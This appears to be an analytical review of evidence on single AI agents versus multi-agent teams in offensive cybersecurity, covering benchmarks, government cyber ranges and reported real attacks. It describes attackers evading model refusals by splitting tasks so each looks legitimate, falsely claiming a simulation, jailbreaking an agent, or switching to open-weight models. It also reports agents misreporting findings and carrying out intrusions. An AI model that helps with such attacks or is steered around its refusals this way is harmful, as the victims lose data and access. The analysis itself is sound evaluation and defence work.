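However, the team ran its own commands, while the single agent wrote out each command for a human operator, who ran it and returned the output. The experiment therefore changes both the number of agents and the way they reach the tools. Qi and colleagues say the single agent relied on an operator because most current models cannot issue commands on their own. But Bouchari and colleagues' lone executor, using GPT-5, issued its own commands.

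Relaying commands through an operator probably slowed the single agent a lot. Both systems had an hour per attempt. With GPT-5, the team's average time on each challenge was between 23 and 30 minutes, while the single agent's was between 46 and 65. The paper doesn't explain why some of these averages exceed the limit. The team's published log for one challenge contains 934 commands. The operator would have had to run a command and return its output about every four seconds to relay that many in an hour. A single agent with direct access to the tools might have done far better than 10 per cent, but the study gives no way to estimate how much better.

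Another confound is that CAESAR's memory lasts from one attempt to the next, so the team's fifth attempt at a challenge can draw on what it learned in the first four. There were five challenges in each category. On the first attempt, the team solved about two web challenges, one binary-exploitation challenge and no reverse-engineering challenges. By the fifth, it solved roughly four, three and four. The single agent averaged 28, 8 and 0 per cent over all five attempts, and the paper describes no comparable memory for it. Much of the team's lead appeared only after it had practised on the same challenges. Learning from earlier attempts is useful to an attacker, but a single agent could also keep notes between attempts.

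A smaller experiment tested whether the same roles would work in social engineering. The team and a single agent each held ten rounds of conversation with a simulated executive who was guarding three secrets. The team obtained secrets 14 times and the single agent seven. Qi and colleagues' table shows that the executive flagged the team in six rounds and the single agent in two, which contradicts their claim that the team had a lower risk of detection.

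### Why independent agents come first in one study and last in another

Studies outside security can help separate the effects of coordination from those of budget. Kim and colleagues tested similar structures on six general benchmarks, in 260 combinations of structure, model and task. Independent agents did much worse than in David and Gervais's study, scoring 35 per cent below a single agent on web research and 70 per cent below on a Minecraft planning task.

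Two design differences explain much of this. Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total number of steps as the single agent, so each member had fewer steps. Their independent team also joined its members' answers together without checking which was right. David and Gervais's agents each made a full attempt, and a working exploit showed which answer to keep. If the attacker has the resources for repeated attempts, repetition works well in security because success is often easy to verify.

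In Kim and colleagues' study, the results of planner-led teams varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a central planner raised average success from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, because several agents could usefully research different parts of a question. On the Minecraft task, it lowered success from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object in three steps. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that every agent could already see, which used up steps without helping.

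In an attack, several agents can search different pages for flaws at the same time, but exploiting a flaw usually takes a series of steps, each of which depends on the last. Of the six benchmarks, Terminal-Bench is the closest to an attack, with command-line tasks that include system administration and security. On this benchmark, independent agents did 2 per cent better than a single agent, and centrally planned teams did 19 per cent worse. Each combination covered only twenty tasks, so the 2 per cent gain amounts to no difference.

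Kim and colleagues also find that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45 per cent of the time. The attack studies fit this only loosely. In David and Gervais's test, extra attempts helped more without source code than with it, and the single agent succeeded a third of the time without it. But the central planner did worse than the single agent in both conditions. Bouchari and colleagues' lone executor already succeeded in half its runs, and adding agents still helped. The threshold comes from a statistical model that explains about 37 per cent of the variation in results, so it is a rough guide at best. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* adds that the model doesn't separate the size of a task from the team's structure, although size should matter most if the purpose of a team is to keep contexts short.

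### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens for questions that require several facts. The team most like a planner with executors splits a question into steps, has a series of workers answer them in order, and combines the results. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent and this team 37.9. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6 and 38.7. Two other kinds of team, one whose members debated and one whose members tried the question independently, had almost caught up with the single agent by then, at 42.0 per cent each. Teams had a clear lead only with 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

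Tran and Kiela concede that a team may do better when a single agent can't make full use of its context. They tested this by damaging the text. When they replaced 70 per cent of it with random words or blanks, the planner-led team overtook the single agent, but the single agent stayed ahead throughout when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

An attacker's context is more like the second case, because scan results are long and mostly irrelevant but not usually corrupted. The experiment therefore supports planner-led attack teams less than the theoretical concession might suggest. However, it tested only one model on text-only questions, and an agent that has taken dozens of steps may have far more irrelevant material in its context.

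The same study provides another example of correlated failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 786 of 1,175 questions as a single agent and 838 as a planner-led team. Both systems failed the same 714 questions, compared with about 560 expected if their failures had been independent. Organising the model into a team changed some of its answers, but the team still failed most of the questions that the single agent failed.

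### Thirteen attack systems on one model

Peng and colleagues compared existing systems instead of building matched versions of one system. They ran thirteen open-source attack systems on the same DeepSeek model and added two general coding agents with a simple prompt as baselines. Each system attempted 22 web challenges twice. A success earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130.

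| System | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Team with parallel solvers | 88 |
| LuaN1ao | Planner-led team | 83 |
| XBow-Comp | Single agent | 77 |
| SickHackShark | Team | 77 |
| Kimi CLI | Baseline coding agent | 72 |
| Claude Code | Baseline coding agent | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 68 |
| CyberStrike | Single agent | 55 |
| Seven others | Teams | 18 to 54 |

The three single agents averaged 67 points and the ten teams 51, but the teams varied so much that the averages mean little. Different groups wrote the systems, with different tools and limits, and Peng and colleagues did not match their budgets. The baselines are more informative. Each had no elaborate division of labour, yet beat seven of the ten specially designed teams on the same 22 challenges.

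Some of the weaker teams had problems much like those of David and Gervais's central planner. In CHYing, the planner usually proposes two approaches and rates its confidence in each, but the agent that receives them often takes the first. In another system, the executor reports too little about its failures, so the planner assigns nearly the same task again. H-Pentest has three planning agents, whose suggestions can conflict. Coordination adds work in these teams without producing much variety or correction.

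The winner, CTFSOLVER, coordinates very little. One agent explores the site and suggests lines of attack, several solvers follow different suggestions in parallel, and the others can stop as soon as one succeeds. Peng and colleagues say this stage is more like several single agents working independently than close teamwork. It resembles the structure that did best in David and Gervais's study, except that the first agent's suggestions lead the solvers to try different approaches.

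LuaN1ao is the best argument for a more involved planner. Its agents share two structured records, one of tasks and one of findings and how they relate, and the planner revises the tasks as results come in. Sharing these records avoids much of the information loss that occurs when agents send each other prose summaries. LuaN1ao scored 83 with its library of security documents and 90 without it, because irrelevant documents sometimes misled the agents. Its higher score is two points above CTFSOLVER's 88, a gap smaller than the value of one successful run on a medium challenge.

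## Newer models without a purpose-built team

Most of the results so far come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may need less help from a designed team. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations. It is a good test case because Anthropic's researchers ran it in a simple scaffold, with no team manager or specialists.

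### Many copies of one agent

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, start Claude Code there, and ask it in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code for possible vulnerabilities and runs the program to test them. It then produces either a bug report with a working demonstration or a statement that it found nothing.

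The researchers first have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. They then have each copy of the model concentrate on a different file, starting with the highest-rated ones, so that hundreds of copies don't find the same bug. Finally, another agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and important.

This setup is much closer to the independent agents in David and Gervais's test than to HPTSA, with the file list added to make the attempts differ. It uses more than one copy of the agent, but the copies never exchange findings, and nothing revises the priorities as results come in.

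The results also depended partly on repetition. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues say nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

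The improvement over earlier models is much too large for repetition to explain. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In another test, each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 did so with none. However, after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them remotely.

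Two outside benchmarks show a similar jump. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which gives the agent 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each model had the same scaffold, up to 300 turns and six trials per flaw. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 21 of the 41. No other model did so in the shared scaffold, and the only other success on the leaderboard was a model that exploited two flaws with a proprietary scaffold. A better scaffold may therefore have added two successes here, compared with the 21 that came from a better model.

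On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws with a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the intended way and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The testers turned off several standard defences for this benchmark, so these figures are higher than either model could achieve against a hardened system. Anthropic ran the Claude trials on both benchmarks itself, although ExploitBench's developers checked the transcripts. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench.

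### What Epoch AI accepted and doubted

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence as of June. It combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some commentators had thought the two models were level, partly because several early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

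Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations that used it published serious vulnerabilities at a rate 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model credits for this work, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then reported one low-severity flaw and four false positives.

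This is the same problem as comparing a team with a single agent on unequal budgets. To separate the effect of the model from that of the spending, someone would have to give an older model the same credits and code. Epoch AI suspects that the practical gain lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The curl result fits the claim about false alarms poorly, though curl's maintainers did say that false positives were rare. The evidence on severity is better. Contractors who reviewed 198 reports for Anthropic gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases.

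### Whole networks

Tests on whole networks matter more to the case for teams. In 2025, a lone model with a command line took critical assets in only three of Incalmo's forty networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested newer models on simulated company networks that it calls cyber ranges.

The first range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates they would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which models an industrial site.

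AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. In December 2026, AISI published results for a harder range called Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the run counts.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
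| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The difference between three successes and six in ten attempts is weak evidence that one version of Mythos Preview is better than the other. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear more than one time in three. The change on Zero Energy, from no successes to success in every completed run, is much harder to attribute to chance.

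Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a deliberately difficult range with three separate groups of Windows systems, endpoint protection and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The designers planted no route through it, and the agent received only its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from several systems and built or repaired their own tools. Designers of earlier agent teams had assigned much of that work to a planner.

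GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

However, the test was easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's configuration let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. No security staff or AI system responded to alerts, one of Windows' stronger protections was off, and AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards. The results show that a general-purpose model can carry a long attack through a hardened network, but not that it could get into one from outside or evade a competent security team.

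There is less evidence about other companies' models. Epoch AI lists scores on CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular built to test models on complete attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2 per cent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, in 36.7 per cent, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. Gemini 3 Pro is older than Mythos Preview, so its score may be a poor guide to what Google's current models can do. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, says open-weight models are four to six months behind the leaders and expects some comparable with Astra during 2027.

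### Against people

CTF competitions offer a more direct comparison with human attackers. In one of the hardest events of 2025, GPT-5 finished 25th, ahead of 93 per cent of the human field. That summer, Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2, a single agent with an elaborate planning module, in a live season on HackTheBox. It solved 10 of 13 newly released machines, failing on both in the hardest category, and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. Leakage is less of a concern because the challenges were new.

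By 2026, many CTF tasks had become too easy for the best models, and AISI was measuring models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's suite has six tasks that it estimates would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. The horizons are rough because AISI has timed people on just over a third of the suite and has few human times for the longest tasks. The suite also can't be used to measure whether adding a planner would help a model that already solves almost all of it.

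### More tokens for one agent

A designer can use extra tokens for a team of agents, repeated attempts or one longer run. Longer runs used to help little because models got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released in November 2025. AISI and Irregular gave agents 10 to 50 times the usual token budget, and the success rate kept rising. Agents solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

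AISI also gave these agents a compaction tool, which let them keep track of more history within a fixed context window. Compaction gives a lone agent part of what a planner-led team offers, because executors in such a team also condense their work into reports.

The returns diminish quickly. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or

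log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6

doublings, at about 5.4 points each. The next 5.4 points would cost another 50 million tokens per attempt. *AISI's Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on the first two ranges, found the same pattern there and no sign of a plateau.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that a low token limit can greatly understate what a model can do. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated time horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite is 12 hours. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did.

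Low limits may also explain part of D-CIPHER's lead over plain agents, which were allowed far fewer steps. However, AISI's experiments varied only the budget of a single agent, so they don't show whether a team would have done better or worse with the same number of tokens.

### Do better models absorb the planner's job?

These results could mean that models now do the planning themselves. Deng and colleagues make this argument about much of the earlier work. They say that summaries made up for short context windows, separate roles for models' trouble following long instructions, and document libraries for their unfamiliarity with the tools. Such designs should matter less as models improve.

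Deng and colleagues' figures support this only weakly. On 104 web challenges, five existing systems scored between 27 and 39 per cent with GPT-4o and between 40 and 49 per cent with GPT-5. The paper divides the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the lowest score and reports a fall from 44 to 22.5 per cent. In percentage points, the gap fell only from 12 to 9, and the scores of four of the same systems spanned 11 points with the newer GPT-5.2. The best multi-agent system led AutoPT, the only single-agent system in the group, by 11 points with GPT-4o, 9 with GPT-5 and 11 with GPT-5.2.

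AutoPT is a weak baseline, though. A bare agent with a command line and GPT-5.2 scored 54 per cent on the web challenges, compared with 50 for AutoPT and 56 and 61 for the two multi-agent teams. On GOAD, the Windows test network, the bare agent and both teams each captured two of the five machines. The better team also had a document library, so its seven-point lead over the bare agent on the web challenges may not come from dividing the work.

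The opposing view is that planning becomes necessary again once the task is long enough. Deng and colleagues sorted their 200 failed attacks by cause. In 42 per cent, the agent lacked a tool or knowledge, or misused a tool. In the other 58 per cent, it had what it needed but forgot things, pursued the wrong lead or failed to connect the stages. Better tools fixed 68 per cent of failures on web challenges, which usually take one to three steps. On GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79 per cent of failures remained regardless of the tools used.

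They blame the second group on agents' inability to judge how hard a line of attack is while pursuing it. PentestGPT v2 therefore calculates a difficulty score for each one:

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S).

H is the estimated number of steps remaining, scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the other options. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the context window already used, and S is the success rate so far. The agent attacks when D is below 0.3 and returns to reconnaissance when D is above 0.6. In between, the model chooses. As an invented example, a confirmed flaw might have H = 0.2, E = 0.8, C = 0.2 and S = 0.8, which gives D = 0.20, so the agent attacks. If the evidence then proves doubtful and attempts keep failing, the values might change to H = 0.8, E = 0.3, C = 0.4 and S = 0.2. D rises to 0.69, and the agent returns to reconnaissance.

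The ablation on GPT-5.2 adds one component at a time.

| Version | Web challenges solved | Practice machines captured (of 13) | GOAD machines captured (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty-guided planning | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Tools helped most on the short tasks and not at all on GOAD, where planning and memory each added one captured machine. One machine is a small difference, but Deng and colleagues report that the full system captured the same four machines in all three trials. The difficulty score can't distinguish a hopeless approach from one that needs a new idea, so the agent gave up after three failures on a practice machine with an undocumented protocol.

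PentestGPT v2 is a single agent, so its results are evidence that explicit planning and memory help on long attacks, but not that a team does. A scaffold can store a plan and a list of stolen passwords without delegating work to other agents, so the need for planning on long tasks is not in itself an argument for hierarchy, though it is often treated as one.

It is also unclear whether the newest models still need this scaffold. Deng and colleagues wrote that larger models alone would not remove planning failures, but the strongest models they tested dated from 2025. Mythos Preview and the Astra models have since completed longer attacks than those on GOAD. Adding PentestGPT v2's planner to GPT-6.2 Astra on a range that Astra sometimes fails would help answer the question. Zero Energy is no longer suitable for this test, at least with its present token limits, because Astra already solves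 it every time.

Others still expect scaffolds to matter. AISI thinks better scaffolding could further improve its results. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, and that assessments should cover the model together with its scaffold, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen sells cyber-defence services, so it has an interest in the warning. Its point is sound, but a scaffold can matter a great deal without containing a team. So far, the jump between model generations has been much larger than any gain shown in a controlled test to come from dividing work among agents.

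### When the model decides whether to form a team

HPTSA's designers fixed its hierarchy before the attack began. Claude Code and similar products instead let the model decide whether to delegate. It can start a sub-agent, give it a task, read its report and then continue alone. The same product may therefore run as a single agent on one target and as a planner with executors on the next. Claude Code rarely delegated in Bouchari and colleagues' test, where it solved 19 of the 30 challenges. A stronger model on a larger target might delegate often.

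A fair test of multi-agent uplift would switch sub-agents on and off at random for the same targets, with the same total budget. Sorting the runs afterwards by whether the model used sub-agents would not measure uplift, because that choice can depend on how the run is going. A model is likely to use sub-agents when a task is large or going badly, so those runs could have a lower success rate even if the sub-agents helped. If a model delegates only after finding a promising lead, those runs could have a higher success rate even if the sub-agents added nothing.

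That budget has to include every agent. If the main agent uses 2 million tokens and starts four sub-agents that use 5 million each, the run uses 22 million tokens. A limit or published figure that covers only the main agent would miss 20 million of them. Elapsed time needs a separate limit because sub-agents can run in parallel.

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, money and time, and to show how success changes as the budget grows. For products with sub-agents, the log should also record when each one started, which model it ran on, what task and tools it received, how many tokens it used and what it reported back. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a sub-agent found the way in or repeated work the main agent had already done. Evaluators should record the exact model version too, because two versions that shared the name Mythos Preview had different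 results on AISI's ranges.

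## Agent teams in real attacks

Outsiders learn about real attacks mostly from companies whose models the attackers used and from investigators who came across the attackers' files. The cases reported since late 2025 include planner-led teams, a set of agents directed by one person, and a lone agent that worked for two weeks. Agents might let an attacker break into systems that were previously too hard, attack more targets, or get the same results with less human labour. The evidence that agents increase scale and reduce labour is much stronger than the evidence that they increase skill.

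### The Claude Code espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

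Claude split each attack into tasks such as scanning, testing passwords and extracting data, and Claude sub-agents carried them out. Ordinary code around the model kept track of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. Planning was therefore split between the model and the code, which puts the design between HPTSA and Incalmo. The attackers used mostly standard open-source tools. They could also confirm automatically that an exploit had worked, much as XBOW does with its validators.

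People still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one published example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator worked for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

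Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The company could observe activity on its own platform, including thousands of requests at a rate of several per second, which is good evidence of automation because no one types that fast. Anthropic inferred the exact percentage from the pace and volume of requests, and the figure measures effort rather than importance. A person who spends five minutes choosing the right target may affect the outcome more than an agent that scans for four hours.

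Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the attackers got into about one target in six. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The laboratory systems that reported nonexistent flags had the same problem, but an intruder has no scoring program to reject a wrong answer.

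Outside security researchers objected that they could check little of the report. It names no victims and lists no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that would help other defenders look for the same attackers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in arguing that models like Claude are crucial for defence, although a company gains little by inventing a misuse of its own product. These doubts seem to weaken the estimate of autonomy and the attribution to China more than the basic claim that somebody used Claude Code in this way.

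The campaign shows greater scale and less human labour, but it is weak evidence of greater skill, because the tools were ordinary and a well-resourced group could presumably have used them without an AI. According to Anthropic, dividing the work helped to hide the operation's purpose from the model, because each sub-agent's task looked legitimate in isolation. The controlled comparisons did not measure this advantage. If a lone agent would have refused the whole job, the team's advantage was that the model cooperated, which is not evidence about whether a planner makes attacks more effective.

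### CyberStrikeAI and its 44 agents

In October 2026 the security company TrendAI reported on three sets of servers that attackers had used, mainly against Japanese organisations. TrendAI says the cases occurred amid a series of data leaks from Japanese websites, which the government had warned about in an alert on 9 October.

The first attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing tool. According to Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), 44 agents shared reconnaissance, finding and exploiting flaws, keeping access, stealing data and writing reports. The platform could also generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese. Over a short period in October, the attacker used it to test at least 19 organisations for vulnerabilities, at least 16 of them in Japan.

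TrendAI confirmed serious breaches at only some of the 19 organisations, and at most it found no evidence that the attacker got in or stole anything. The servers did contain a report on each organisation. According to NDTV, the reports all had the same format and each had its own evidence log, so TrendAI concluded that the process was automated and systematic. That seems reasonable, though matching reports are better evidence of how the findings were written up than of who chose the targets.

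The number 44 is also weak evidence about the design, because a platform may have 44 agents available and use only a few on a given target. NDTV adds that investigators did not identify the models. Without knowing the models or how many agents ran, nobody can tell whether this team was more capable than the laboratory ones or just had a longer list of roles.

TrendAI's other two cases involved more human work. In one, a person used a language model to plan attacks and develop tools. This attacker broke into a mapping server that still had its default password and stole land records, business records, Windows credentials and email. In the other, TrendAI judged from the style of the scripts that an experienced attacker had written them with AI, but it had no direct evidence. The documented theft in the first case was at least as large as that by the 44 agents, although the targets differed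 too much for a fair comparison.

All three attackers relied on familiar weaknesses such as outdated systems, exposed administration pages and default passwords. TrendAI says attackers can now examine many targets in parallel, in the local language, and keep going.

### BOSSAI: twelve agents and a human planner

In November 2026, the security company Acronis reported a different arrangement, in which one operator used twelve agents to attack organisations in eleven countries. Its researchers called the system BOSSAI. They found it on what appeared to be a misconfigured development server that held more than 90,000 files, including chat histories and about nine gigabytes of logs.

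Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that some agents wrote code, some scanned websites and others carried out attacks. It also reports that the agents did not interact with each other and that the operator coordinated their work, so the operator was the planner and the agents were executors. This roughly reverses PentestGPT's arrangement, in which the human only ran the commands.

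The operator assigned tasks and watched progress through the chat apps WeChat and LINE, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). Several tools did not require approval, so the agents could make small decisions themselves. Reusable instructions carried procedures and details about targets from one campaign to the next, much as CAESAR's shared memory did between attempts.

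The confirmed results were serious but uneven. The agents took data from a patient-care platform run by Taipei's fire department and collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico. In Thailand they identified 489 targets at 45 universities and extracted data from three of the universities (about 7 per cent). This figure is unusually useful because it includes the targets that yielded nothing, but it covers only one country and does not account for how hard the agents tried at each university.

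Acronis concludes that one person can now do what once required a team. The logs support this as a claim about labour, since a single operator directed work against hundreds of organisations, but it is harder to tell whether that operator lacked the skill to do any of it by hand. BOSSAI also isn't evidence that a language model can do the planning, because a person had to connect the agents' findings.

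### A planner-led team in Taiwan

The real case most like ARTEMIS became public in August 2026. The Israeli company Dream recovered an archive of 1,395 files from an attack on an unnamed Asian government, which the *Financial Times* identified as Taiwan's. According to Tom's Hardware, the attackers built their system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two general-purpose agent frameworks that anyone can download. Up to eight agents ran in parallel, the same maximum as in the ARTEMIS study.

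The system ranked possible attack paths and changed the ranking as evidence came in. When one method failed, it assigned another agent to search for an alternative. SecurityBrief Asia reports that separate agents handled different targets and techniques, and that the operation ran in twelve waves over about four days. It mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The system's planning was much closer to the revisable planning of HPTSA than to that of the central planner David and Gervais tested, which could make only one guess.

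Dream called the attack autonomous from end to end. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack on government agencies in July but described it as a combination of manual work and AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. Cris Thomas of the code-security company Semgrep pointed out that somebody still had to choose whom to attack. Many other security professionals also did not go as far as calling it fully autonomous, according to SC Media.

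The archive provides better evidence than most sources do of how a real team reassigned work after a failure. It supports the claims of greater scale and less labour, and perhaps of some skill in adapting. But it can't show that eight agents were needed, and the model behind them is unknown.

### A lone agent in a European telecom network

A single agent has also carried out a long attack across several machines. Malbear Labs found more than 70 session transcripts in an attacker's unprotected directory and published its findings in November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent running on DeepSeek Flash that spent more than two weeks attacking a telecom provider and thirteen organisations that used its data centre. The operator set the range of targets, put three machines off limits and otherwise sent mostly brief messages,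 such as instructions to continue.

The agent got in through a known telephone platform flaw that the manufacturer had fixed in August, and exploited older flaws to reach other machines. It changed approach without instructions when security software blocked one of its methods, and wrote a replacement when the software blocked a networking tool. HPTSA relied on a planner and a manager to make this kind of switch.

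The transcripts show the agent extracting passwords and private keys. The agent also reported reaching millions of patient records, but Malbear's post does not say whether anyone checked this with the victims. Still, the case shows that a single agent can save an attacker a great deal of labour. It also fits the laboratory finding that newer models can handle long attacks alone, although the comparison is difficult because the agent worked for two weeks and the laboratory tests lasted a few hours.

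The security company Unit 42 describes a less successful lone agent. When the agent's first exploits failed because of how the target was configured, it searched ten families of products for serious known flaws and chose seven to pursue. The campaign still had limited effects.

### Google's reporting and ready-made tools

The strongest hint of greater skill comes from Google. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Threat Tracking Report*, Google's Threat Intelligence Group announced in May 2026 that it had found the first case of an attacker successfully using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. A criminal group was preparing to use the exploit in a large-scale attack. Google inferred the use of AI from traces in the code and said the model was not Mythos.

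Writing an exploit for an unknown flaw is a greater achievement than logging in with a default password. But traces of AI use in code can't show how much of the work the AI did, whether the group could have managed without it, or whether it used a team of agents. Google also found the North Korean group APT45 using AI to check thousands of exploits, which mainly increases the scale of the group's work.

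Attackers can use an existing agent team instead of designing their own. PentAGI, a free penetration-testing tool, has a main agent that delegates research, coding and testing to other agents. CyberStrikeAI is also free. Such tools have legitimate uses, and their availability is not evidence of how often attackers succeed with them.

JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response centre, provides some evidence of how widely attackers use AI tools. Unlike TrendAI or Acronis, it doesn't sell security software. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that most of the servers hosted AI platforms such as Artex, another penetration-testing tool, and appeared to be looking for flaws and trying to steal configuration files. JPCERT/CC was tracking 600 to 700 of them. It could see the tools on the servers but had to infer what many of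 the servers were for.

Target lists are an even weaker measure of success, because a listed site may not have been attacked, let alone breached. Cisco Talos found a target list of about 170,000 web addresses in a file belonging to a group that used AI to refine exploits and automate its work after a break-in. Talos identified affected servers in five countries.

Agents can also save labour before an attack begins. Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company found an intruder using about twelve agents, each on its own virtual machine, to develop and test malware. The agents produced about 80 modules, and the intruder later used their work to deploy ransomware and steal data. Sophos says the methods were not new but that the agents cut weeks of repetitive manual work to days. The agents were closer to a software team than to HPTSA, since they wrote and tested code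 rather than looking for a way into a network.

### How much model refusals limit attackers

BOSSAI provides the clearest evidence that refusals can hinder an attacker. Cybernews reports that commercial models helped BOSSAI's operator build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Some Chinese models also refused, with lectures on cyber law. The operator turned to less capable open-weight models on rented hardware, and these made many mistakes.

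*Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026) describes 28 chat sessions between a ransomware gang and a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gang falsely claimed that the attacks were a simulation. Gambit, the security company that found the logs, says the agent carried out hundreds of malicious operations and refused only a handful of times.

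A Gambit researcher guessed that the agent made the gang 30 to 50 per cent faster. That is plausible for an assistant that takes over routine steps, but nobody timed the gang working without it. Reuters identified six of the victims but could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins.

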